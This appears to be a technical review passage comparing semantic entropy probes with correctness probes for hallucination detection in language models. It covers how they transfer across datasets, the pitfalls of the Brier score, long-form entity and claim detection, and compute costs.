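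A more direct test would measure how well each probe predicts its own target on the unseen datasets. Suppose the semantic entropy probe's AUROC for its target fell from 0.85 to 0.80, while the correctness probe's fell from 0.80 to 0.65. That would be good evidence that hidden states represent uncertainty more consistently across datasets than correctness. The published results for unseen datasets report only how well the probes detect errors.

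Unreliable labels can explain only part of the semantic entropy probe's lead on unseen datasets. The lead averages 9.0 points for short answers, which the researchers graded by word overlap, and 4.2 for sentence-length answers, which a language model graded. Part of that difference was already present on familiar data, where the correctness probe also did relatively better with sentence-length answers. From familiar to unseen data, the lead grows by 7.6 points for short answers and 6.2 for sentence-length answers, so most of the growth remains when the grading is better.

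Their other explanation is that correctness probes learn cues specific to the training dataset, such as the model usually being right about a subject that rarely comes up elsewhere. A semantic entropy probe could learn many of the same cues, though. If a model knows little about film, its answers about film will tend to be both inconsistent and wrong, so a probe trained on either kind of label will learn that film questions are risky. The explanation works only if training on correctness labels makes probes rely on such cues more than training on entropy labels does.

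A correctness probe may learn to recognise subjects on which the model is consistently wrong, since only correctness labels mark those subjects as risky. This helps the probe on familiar data but may mislead it on a dataset where the same subjects are easy. That could explain why it roughly ties with the semantic entropy probe on familiar data but does worse on unseen datasets. An experimenter could test this by choosing training questions so that the model has the same error rate on every subject. If subject cues are to blame, this change should improve the correctness probe's transfer more than the semantic entropy probe's.

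Neither explanation guarantees that semantic entropy will track errors on a new dataset. Better transfer would help little on TruthfulQA, where even full semantic-entropy sampling detected errors poorly. The four datasets compared here consist mostly of questions about facts that a model either knows or guesses at, which suits an entropy target.

### How badly correctness probes can transfer

By 2024, evidence had accumulated that probes transfer poorly to new datasets. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to find hallucinated passages in three tasks in which a model writes from a source text. On data like their training data, the probes outperformed an expert human annotator at picking out responses that contained hallucinations. But they transferred poorly between tasks, and from errors that people had edited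 into a text to errors that a model had made. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked more generally whether a single boundary in a model's hidden states separates correct from incorrect outputs on all datasets, or whether probes only fit patterns in their training data.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied how well probes transfer between datasets, using ten datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first improved the probe by reading the hidden state at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, reading there instead of at the second-last token raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.85. The improved probes still transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need other skills, such as judging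 the sentiment of a film review, the probes did no better than scores computed from the model's token probabilities, which require no training.

This finding is compatible with the semantic entropy probe's lead. Kossen and colleagues used four datasets that all involve recalling facts, so a correctness probe should transfer between them to some extent, but it can still do worse than a semantic entropy probe. They did not try reading the hidden state at the answer itself, which might have improved both probes on sentence-length answers.

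*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations in text that models wrote from supplied material. The dataset covers question answering, summarisation and describing businesses from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

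These unequal rates let a detector score well by recognising the task. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712. On the same data, a semantic entropy probe has a published AUROC of 0.714, and Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifier has 0.704. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a logistic regression could identify the data-to-text task perfectly from the model's hidden states. The probes may not have relied on recognising the task, but their overall scores are no evidence that they did more than that.

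On new data, the detectors did little better than guessing:

| Detector | RAGTruth | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.749 | 0.552 |

A logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task also failed on SQuAD, with an AUROC of 0.509, even though both involve answering questions from a passage. People graded the RAGTruth answers, while a language model graded the SQuAD answers, so the type of label changed along with the dataset.

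The researchers also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Logistic regression scored between 0.45 and 0.56, but it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when they trained and tested it on the same task, so its score could not fall far before reaching chance. They had chosen its layer for performance on the three tasks combined, where recognising the task helps a detector score higher. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 0.65 on one pair of different tasks, so not every result was near chance.

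These transfer tests do not include the semantic entropy probe. They also cover detecting text that contradicts or goes beyond its source, which is a different error from answering a trivia question wrongly from memory. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may transfer better between particular datasets or with a narrower definition of hallucination.

Probes lose less performance when the test data differs less from the training data. In *HACK* (2025), linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 5% when the prompt changed but the questions still came from TriviaQA. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) describes probes trained with perturbed data and a constraint meant to make their scores more stable. When trained on TriviaQA and tested on CoQA (questions in a conversation) and PopQA (questions about individual people and things),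 they scored 5 to 16 points lower in area under the precision-recall curve than probes trained on the test dataset itself. This measure depends on how common errors are, so these losses cannot be compared directly with losses in AUROC. Still, they show that a probe can keep much of its performance on a new question-answering dataset.

### A test with the opposite result

Suresh and colleagues compared a semantic entropy probe with several correctness probes on unseen datasets, and the correctness probes did much better. Their own method, CLAP, takes the hidden states from every layer as a sequence and feeds them to a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. For each layer, they also trained a plain logistic regression on the correctness labels. Their five datasets were TriviaQA, NQ and three sets of questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The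 Wikidata questions are about which country a city is in, when a sports player was born and who appeared in a film. Training on each dataset and testing on each of the others gives twenty pairs.

They report CLAP's advantage as a percentage of the other probe's AUROC. If CLAP's AUROC is $C$ and its gain is $g$, the other probe has an AUROC of

$$\frac{C}{1+g}.$$

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the others follow from this formula:

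| Model | CLAP's gain over semantic entropy probe | CLAP's gain over last-layer correctness probe | Last-layer correctness probe's gain over semantic entropy probe | CLAP AUROC at which semantic entropy probe has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 45.2% | 4.9% | 38% | 0.726 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35.6% | 5.1% | 29% | 0.678 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.1% | 6.3% | 18% | 0.626 |
| Alpaca-7B | 18.0% | 0.9% | 17% | 0.590 |
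| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1% | 2.4% | 12% | 0.576 |

CLAP's design accounts for little of its lead over the semantic entropy probe, because even a logistic regression on the last layer beats that probe by 12% to 38%. (These derived figures are approximate, since averaging the percentages over pairs gives a slightly different result from comparing average AUROCs.) CLAP does not always beat the simpler correctness probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did 1.6% worse than a logistic regression on the layer that had worked best on the training dataset.

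The result for Llama-7B is hard to accept as reported. Unless CLAP's AUROC averaged at least 0.726 on unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probe did worse than guessing. The paper gives CLAP's AUROC for only two of the twenty pairs, both tested on the city questions: 0.574 when trained on TriviaQA and 0.558 when trained on NQ. The other eighteen pairs would have to average at least 0.744 for the overall average to reach 0.726. That is possible, but high for unseen data, since CLAP scored only 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on NQ when it was trained on those datasets.

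If the two published pairs were typical, the semantic entropy probe would have an AUROC of about 0.39. A score that far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the probe's ranking would raise it to about 0.61, ahead of CLAP. The low score may come from a simple mistake, such as treating a high probability of high entropy as a sign of a correct answer.

The low score could also be genuine if right answers varied more than wrong ones. A model might give a different correct name each time it is asked for an actor in a well-known film, but always guess the same wrong country for an obscure city. If 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones had high entropy, even a perfect predictor of the high-or-low label would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.4 − 0.6)/2, or 0.40, for detecting wrong answers. But only four of the twenty pairs use the film questions as the test, so these alone probably couldn't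 bring the average below 0.5.

Suresh and colleagues do not report, in their account of this test or in their implementation details, which hidden state the semantic entropy probe used, how many answers they sampled or where they set the threshold between high and low entropy. The probe is unlikely to be a mislabelled correctness probe, like the one in *OpenHalDet*, because it would then have scored about as well as the other correctness probes. Without the absolute scores and these construction details, the test is weak evidence against semantic entropy as a target. It is better evidence that elaborate correctness probes transfer only slightly better than simple ones.

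### A third target, and the trouble with the Brier score

Cao and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on NQ, using seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Besides semantic entropy and answer correctness, they tried their own self-assessment score as a target. To compute it, they sampled several answers, grouped them by meaning and turned the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option containing its greedy answer. Like semantic entropy, it requires sampling but no reference answers.

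All the probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state at the second-to-last token, trained on about 7,000 questions. On TriviaQA, the probe trained on the self-assessment scores did about as well as the correctness probe. On NQ, it did substantially better than both the correctness and semantic entropy probes. The researchers plot the results by layer without listing the values, and do not state which of those two did better on NQ. The AUROC scales on their plots run from 0.60 to 0.90 for TriviaQA and from 0.60 to 0.80 for NQ, so the probes seem to have lost some performance but stayed above chance.

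Their main plot, for Qwen2.5-32B, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a predicted probability $p$ and the outcome $y$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a lower score is better. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order. This puts a semantic entropy probe at a disadvantage, because it outputs the probability that entropy is high, not the probability that the answer is wrong.

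The penalty can be large even when the ranking is perfect. In the earlier example where 75% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones had high entropy, the ideal semantic entropy probe gave a score of 0.695 to answers with a 90% chance of being wrong and 0.255 to answers with a 10% chance. For an answer whose true chance of being wrong is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

An ideal correctness probe outputs $p = q$, which makes the last term zero and gives a score of 0.09 for both kinds of answer. The semantic entropy probe scores 0.132 on the risky answers and 0.114 on the safe ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it averages 0.123, about a third worse than the correctness probe, although both rank the answers identically and so have the same AUROC. A few hundred graded answers would be enough to convert the semantic entropy probe's scores into error probabilities,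 but the method would then need correctness labels.

Moving to a new dataset distorts the Brier score for correctness probes too. Llama-2-70B, for example, got 15% of TriviaQA questions and 42% of NQ questions wrong when it answered in sentences. A probe that always predicts the same chance of error can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but its Brier score on NQ would be about 0.31 if it always predicted 15% and 0.24 if it always predicted 42%. Part of the difference between probes on the main plot may therefore reflect how closely their average predictions happen to match the error rate on NQ.

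The AUROC plots avoid this problem, and Cao and colleagues provide them for all seven models, but their written conclusion refers to the Brier plot. There is still good reason to expect the self-assessment target to work well. On TriviaQA, their score for Qwen2.5-32B, computed in full from 16 extra samples, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.871 for semantic entropy, so a probe trained on it has labels that agree better with correctness. They also sampled at temperature 0.5, half the usual setting for semantic entropy probes, which makes answers vary less and may have made the entropy labels less informative.

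The experiment partly supports the idea that targets computed from the model's own behaviour transfer better than correctness labels. The idea is incomplete, though, because semantic entropy is such a target and did worse than self-assessment.

### Training on several datasets

Correctness probes might transfer better if they were trained on a wider range of questions, but only if hidden states contain a signal of correctness that all datasets share. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports evidence against a shared signal. Linear classifiers trained on different tasks had very different weights, and when training included a penalty that sets most weights to zero, they used almost entirely different dimensions of the hidden state.

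Different weights do not always mean different predictions, however. Many numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together, so two probes can use different ones and still rank answers in nearly the same order. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes with a measure that allows for this:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

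Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which describes how their dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, before the scores are converted to probabilities. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, whereas the ordinary comparison of weights explained 56%. Applying it to semantic entropy probes and correctness probes trained on different datasets would show which target gives more consistent scores.

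Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B and statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The same probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two other kinds of statement. In one, the model lies by abandoning its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model is told to act dishonestly, so a true statement is unexpected. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on all of them as the best individual probes.

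This shows that one linear probe can work on very different datasets, but the experiment didn't test whether mixed training helps on an unseen dataset, because the probe was trained on examples from every test dataset. The labels also covered true and false statements or deliberate lies, not right and wrong answers to questions.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. Adding code examples to mathematical training data substantially improved error detection in code without hurting it in mathematics, but code was no longer an unfamiliar domain once the training data included it. The detector scores individual tokens, and the result is more about the value of varied training data than about hidden-state probes.

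Choosing between semantic entropy and correctness still requires an experiment that trains both probes on several datasets and tests them on one left out. The captions in Kossen and colleagues' paper describe this experiment, so the confusion over their procedure matters. A useful version would also vary the number of training datasets while keeping the total number of questions fixed. If the semantic entropy probe's lead shrank with each added dataset, dataset-specific cues would probably explain the lead, and a developer with enough varied labels could overcome them.

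### Which disagreements come from the design

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the designs are side by side:

| Study | Training data | Test data | Main measure | Semantic entropy probe in transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues | One of four question-answering datasets (three, by some captions) | The others | Difference in AUROC | Yes |
| Suresh and colleagues | One of five datasets, three of them from Wikidata | The other four | Percentage gain in AUROC | Yes, construction unclear |
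| Cao and colleagues | TriviaQA | NQ | Brier score and AUROC | Yes |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | SQuAD with passages | AUROC | Not in the main tests |

The near-chance results from RAGTruth are consistent with semantic entropy probes holding up better on unseen datasets, since those results mainly concern correctness detectors and a different type of error. They are also consistent with the smaller losses of probes trained on TriviaQA, because moving between sets of factual questions is a smaller change than moving from business descriptions and summaries to questions. Cao and colleagues' results for the two standard probes depend partly on the Brier score, and their main finding is about a third training target.

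The disagreement between Kossen et al. and Suresh et al. is harder to explain. Both tested the two targets on unseen factual questions, but the target that did better in one study did much worse in the other. The Wikidata questions may weaken the link between entropy and error, and grading by word overlap may have affected the studies differently. Neither seems enough to explain why a lead of several points in one study became a deficit of 12% to 38% in the other.

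Researchers could narrow down the cause by measuring, on Suresh and colleagues' twenty pairs, how well the semantic entropy probe predicts entropy and how well fully sampled semantic entropy detects errors. If the probe predicts entropy well but sampled entropy detects errors poorly, semantic entropy is an unsuitable target for those datasets. If sampled entropy detects errors well but the probe predicts it poorly, the problem is the probe's construction or its transfer to new datasets. Testing the probe on held-out questions from its own training dataset would then show which, because a properly built probe should predict entropy there even if it doesn't transfer.

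## How close each probe comes to full sampling

On short factual questions, full semantic-entropy sampling usually detects errors better than either probe. In two recent comparisons on the kind of data the probes were trained on, sampling beat the semantic entropy probe by an average of 4 AUROC points in one and 7 in the other, and the correctness probe by 1 and 4 respectively. On long answers, probes trained on fact-checked text have outperformed sampling, but semantic entropy is harder to apply to long answers, so these results may understate how well it can work.

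### The gap on short answers

On unseen datasets, Kossen and colleagues found that the semantic entropy probe approached full sampling but did not match it, and the correctness probe did worse still. The semantic entropy probe also fell short of two other methods that sample ten answers: naive entropy, which skips the grouping by meaning, and p(True), which shows the model some worked examples and asks it whether its own answer is true. The paper plots these scores as bars without listing the values, so the exact gaps are not reported. Probes are at a disadvantage on a new dataset because they can learn patterns specific to their training data, while semantic entropy needs no training data.

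Phillips and colleagues give exact figures for familiar data, averaged over their four models. The brackets show how far each probe falls short of sampling ten answers:

| Dataset | Full sampling | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 (0.081) | 0.801 (0.025) |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 (0.037) | 0.721 (0.039) |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 (0.092) | 0.659 (0.043) |

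One model accounts for much of the gap between the probes and sampling on MedicalQA. With Ministral-8B, sampling reached 0.772, while the probes were close to chance at 0.539 and 0.569. Across the other three models, the semantic entropy probe averaged 0.045 below sampling, and the correctness probe averaged 0.010 above it.

Sampling beat the semantic entropy probe in all twelve model-dataset pairs, though once by only 0.001. The correctness probe beat sampling in three pairs and tied in a fourth. Its best-known win was with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.888 and sampling scored 0.844. With about 150 test questions, that lead is only slightly more than one standard deviation.

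The larger test in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* supports the result. It computed semantic entropy from 32 samples, which should have helped sampling. The table shows the correctness probe's lead over sampling on TriviaQA, in AUROC points, for the four models in both tests:

| Model | 150 test questions | 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +4.4 | +1.6 |
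| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −7.1 | −3.9 |
| Ministral-8B | −7.3 | −6.5 |

In both tests, the correctness probe does at least as well as sampling for Qwen and Gemma but clearly worse for Llama and Ministral. The better method therefore seems to depend on the language model, so a developer would need to test both on their own model.

The gap between each probe and full sampling also depends on the questions. Across all seven models in the larger test, sampling averages 0.804 on TriviaQA, 3.3 points above the correctness probe and 4.5 above the semantic entropy probe. On MMLU, sampling averages 0.663, 1.6 points below the correctness probe and 3.5 above the semantic entropy probe. The correctness probe beats sampling on MMLU for four of the seven models. *The Confidence Manifold* found a much larger lead for correctness probes on TruthfulQA, where models give many wrong answers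 confidently.

The probes in both tests read the hidden state before the model answers, while sampling uses ten or more finished answers. Reading the state after the answer might bring the probes closer to sampling.

### Why the semantic entropy probe usually trails its target

Full sampling misclassifies an answer when entropy and correctness disagree. A semantic entropy probe repeats those mistakes and makes more when it predicts the entropy wrongly.

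In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a perfect predictor of high or low entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.775. Suppose a probe recognises 85% of the high-entropy questions and 85% of the low-entropy ones, and its mistakes have nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. It then flags 67.5% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.69. In general, if the probe recognises a share $s$ of high-entropy questions and a share $r$ of low-entropy ones,

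$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{entropy}} - 0.5)(s + r - 1).$$

Here the last factor is 0.7, so the probe keeps 70% of its target's advantage over guessing. The semantic entropy probes of Phillips and colleagues kept about 75% of that advantage on TriviaQA, 86% on BioASQ and 54% on MedicalQA.

More training data can improve the probe's predictions of entropy, and Kossen and colleagues expect larger training sets to narrow the gap with full sampling. But entropy and correctness would still disagree on some answers, such as confidently wrong ones. A correctness probe trains on labels that mark these answers as wrong, so it can outperform full sampling if the hidden states distinguish them from right answers. It can also do worse, because it has to learn from a limited number of imperfect labels.

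A semantic entropy probe beat the entropy it was trained to predict in only one case across the seven models and two datasets. With Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the probe scored 0.643 and entropy from 32 samples scored 0.605, a difference of only about 1.6 standard deviations. Unlike sampling, the probe can rank questions whose entropy is zero, and it can average out some of the chance variation in its training labels.

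### Long answers with labels from web search

A long answer can mix true and false details, so one score for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They tested the probes on entities, their term for names, dates, places, citations and similar details. The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from their own LongFact++, which is ten times larger and adds biographies, court cases and requests for references.

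Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, used web search to label the entities in each answer as supported, not supported or lacking enough information to decide. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

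The linear probe takes its input from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The training set for the two main models contained about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, including some short answers to TriviaQA questions.

Semantic entropy normally describes a whole question, so Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it to entities. They cut the answer off just before each entity and had the model continue from there ten times, writing at most twice as many tokens as the entity contained. GPT-4.1 judged which continuations meant the same, and the entropy of the resulting groups became the entity's score. These are the AUROCs:

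| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy | Llama-3.3-70B, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ | 0.708 | 0.868 | 0.676 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (medical, no training prompts) | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.604 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| MATH (no training prompts) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

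On long answers from LongFact++, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe catches 62% of hallucinated entities for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one. Semantic entropy catches 24% and 29%. Obeso and colleagues still consider their detectors too unreliable for deployment.

They also trained a version that adjusts the language model, which raised the AUROC on LongFact++ to 0.904 and 0.927. This version is not a probe in the sense used here, because the language model does not stay fixed.

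### Whether the comparison is fair to semantic entropy

The adaptation puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. After the words "She was born in", a model can correctly continue with either a year or a town, so the continuations may differ even if the model knows both. Errors earlier in the answer can instead make the continuations agree. Once the model has invented a court case, it may give the same invented year each time. The probe also reads the entity itself, whereas the ten continuations depend only on the text before it.

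Perplexity beat this version of semantic entropy on LongFact++ with much less compute. It measures how improbable the generated tokens were under the model, and it scored 0.747 for the smaller model and 0.731 for the larger one without any sampling. Phillips and colleagues found the reverse on short TriviaQA answers, where sampled semantic entropy scored 0.826 and a token-probability measure similar to perplexity scored 0.646. This suggests that the adaptation loses much of what makes semantic entropy useful on short answers.

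The labels may also favour the probe. Claude labelled both the training and test answers, so the probe could have learned Claude's labelling habits, such as marking obscure details as unverifiable. The probe's lead on HealthBench does not rule this out, because the prompts are new but Claude labelled those answers too.

MATH, a set of mathematics problems, allows a fairer comparison. The test uses nearly the usual form of semantic entropy, computed from the final answers of ten sampled solutions, and the labels do not come from the web-search process. The probe was not trained on mathematics, but it roughly tied with semantic entropy for the smaller model and beat it by 7 points for the larger one. However, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which may have hidden some of the model's uncertainty.

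The TriviaQA scores are harder to interpret because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removes most right answers with high entropy, which lower sampling's score. It also removes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and sampling would often detect the wrong answers to those questions. The scores therefore aren't comparable with those from ordinary TriviaQA tests.

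The filter allows a rough estimate of how many errors are consistent across samples. If every remaining right answer had zero entropy, the AUROC of sampling would be $(1+t)/2$, where $t$ is the share of wrong answers with any disagreement among the samples. The measured AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.810 would then imply no disagreement for 18% of the smaller model's wrong answers and 38% of the larger model's. These are upper limits, because any entropy among the right answers would also lower the AUROC. Still, consistent errors may make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

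Obeso and colleagues show that a probe trained on factual labels can beat sampling with their adapted semantic entropy, which reached only 0.60 to 0.72 on long answers. They did not train a probe on semantic entropy, which would have been a weak target, so their results do not directly compare the two training targets.

Labels for short answers are much easier to obtain, but they can't fully replace labels for long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

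### Long answers with fact-checked claims

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) label whole claims instead of entities. They use GPT-4o mini to split each long answer into short claims that make sense on their own. They then feed each claim back into a language model and train a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the claim is true. Four of the paper's six authors had worked on the original semantic entropy probe.

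They trained on between 1,500 and 4,500 claims per model, drawn from answers to LongFact prompts and checked by web search. They then tested on claims from biographies of 30 people, checked against Wikipedia. Both the subject matter and the method of checking therefore differed between training and testing. The AUROC rose slowly with the size of the model:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.726 |
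| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.736 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.745 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.758 |

These scores are well below those of Obeso and colleagues, but the tests are too different to rank the probes. The scores do show that a correctness probe can stay useful when the topics change. Training on biographies and testing on LongFact's wider range of subjects worked less well.

Han and colleagues used Farquhar and colleagues' method for measuring semantic entropy in long text. For each claim, GPT-4o mini writes questions that the claim would answer, and the main model answers each question several times. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions. Asking questions avoids the problem that a sentence could continue in several correct ways, although a badly chosen question can still have several correct answers.

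The probes outperformed semantic entropy in this comparison too. They did about as well as the best sampling methods, which measure how often a claim recurs across several complete answers, and used up to 100 times less computation. The paper plots the sampling scores but doesn't list them. Because semantic entropy takes so much computation, it was tested on only a random 20% of the test claims, or about 350 for Llama-3.1-8B. An AUROC near 0.7 from that many claims has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a small lead over semantic entropy could be due to chance.

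Han and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy works for simple definitions but works poorly for complicated claims, for which it is hard to write a suitable question. That would also make entropy labels less useful for long text. But they did not train a semantic entropy probe on the same claims, so they provide no direct evidence about which target is better.

### Predicting the whole spread of meanings

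Semantic self-distillation, the method proposed in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, replaces the high-or-low label with the whole distribution of meanings. An embedding model turns each of 32 sampled answers into a vector that represents its meaning, which the researchers compress to 16 numbers. A small neural network then learns to predict the distribution of these vectors from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It describes the distribution as a weighted sum of bell curves:

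$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \sigma_k^2(h)\right)$$

Here $z$ is an answer's vector, $h$ is the hidden state, and $K$ is the number of bell curves, at most ten. The network outputs a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a set of widths $\sigma_k$ for each curve. Training adjusts the network so that the sampled answers fall where the predicted density is high. The risk score is

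$$-\log \int q(z \mid h)^2\,dz,$$

which increases as the distribution spreads out. For a single bell curve in one dimension, doubling the width adds log 2, or 0.69. A formula gives the exact score for any number of curves, so the system does not need to sample when it answers a new question.

On TriviaQA, the network scored 0.708 and the spread of the 32 sampled vectors scored 0.699, while on MMLU they scored 0.623 and 0.647. Compressing each answer to 16 numbers weakens the sampled spread, so the network recovers less of what sampling provides than these scores suggest. With 128 numbers per answer, the sampled spread rose to 0.757 on TriviaQA, while the network stayed at about 0.70. Ordinary semantic entropy from the same number of samples scored 0.804.

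The network's own scores may also be slightly too high, because the paper reports the design with the highest AUROC for each model, apparently chosen using the test questions. For three models, it also reports the average over 16 designs on TriviaQA, which is 2.5 to 4 points lower than the chosen design's score.

For these three models, the rank correlation between the predicted and sampled spread averaged between 0.32 and 0.60. Larger networks did not detect errors better, so the single hidden state they take as input may not contain enough information about the spread. On a dataset not used in training, the sampled spread beat the network in all six tests, by an average of 2 points on TriviaQA and 6 on MMLU.

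The predicted distribution can also show whether an answer is typical of those the model would give to a question. For most models, it distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95. It was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62. This is expected if many wrong answers are plausible, because a confidently wrong answer is highly typical of the model's answers.

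### Using fewer samples

Another approach is to use fewer samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that its Bayesian method matches Farquhar and colleagues' method at detecting hallucinations with 53% as many samples. The Bayesian method estimates entropy more accurately from a given number of samples.

The Bayesian estimate remains useful with a single sampled answer, so it must draw on something other than disagreement between answers. Discrete semantic entropy is always zero when computed from one answer, so it cannot rank questions.

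A 47% reduction would lower the average number of samples from ten to 5.3. This still takes much more compute than a probe, but like full sampling, it doesn't require a training set of hidden states.

### What each option costs per question

Suppose a question has 30 tokens and a typical answer has 20. Producing a plain answer then means processing 50 tokens. To sample ten more answers, the model must write another 200 tokens, but it can reuse its processing of the question if the software stores it:

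| Option | Tokens processed | Cost relative to a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either probe, question declined before answering | 30 | 0.6 |
| Either probe, question answered | 50 | 1.0 |
| Semantic self-distillation, question answered | 50 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian sampling, 5.3 extra answers on average | 156 | 3.1 |
| Full sampling, ten extra answers | 250 | 5.0 |

If the model has to process the question again for every answer, full sampling takes 11 times as much computation as a plain answer, and Bayesian sampling takes 6.3 times as much. Full sampling also requires up to 90 entailment checks to group ten answers. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

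The table leaves out the probes' own compute, which is negligible. Even the largest network in semantic self-distillation, with about 10 million parameters, adds less than 1% to the compute for one token.

Sampling for each entity in a long answer can take even more computation. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 40 entities. Generating ten continuations of up to ten tokens for each entity requires processing up to 4,000 more tokens, if the software reuses its processing of the preceding text. Comparing every pair of continuations for each entity in both directions requires 3,600 entailment judgments. A linear probe scores the same entities while the model writes the answer.

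The claim probe of Han and colleagues takes more computation than a probe that runs on tokens as the model generates them, because another model must first split the answer into claims and a language model must then process each claim. The sampling methods they tested need the same splitting and also generate more text.

### When the training cost is repaid

A probe moves computation from everyday use to training. If the experimenter labels $N$ training questions with $S$ samples each, plus one greedy answer for the hidden state, and full sampling would need ten extra answers per live question, the semantic entropy probe repays its sampling cost after

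$$\frac{N(S+1)}{10}$$

live questions. With 2,000 training questions and ten samples each, this is 2,200 questions. With the 4,000 questions and 32 samples used in the self-distillation experiments, it is 13,200. Both figures assume answers of similar length and leave out the grouping, which both methods need.

If reference answers already exist, a correctness probe can save as much compute as its labelling used sooner than a semantic entropy probe can. Labelling 2,000 questions takes 2,000 greedy answers and 2,000 judgments by a language model. If a judgment takes as much compute as an answer, the total is equivalent to 4,000 answers, which the probe saves over 400 live questions.

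Paying for new correctness labels can greatly delay the point at which a probe saves money. Suppose generating text costs one dollar per million tokens. Sampling ten extra answers of 20 tokens then costs $0.0002 per question. If experts charge one dollar per label, 2,000 labels cost $2,000, and the savings from not sampling cover that only after ten million questions. Someone with few reference answers would have a strong financial reason to use semantic entropy labels instead.

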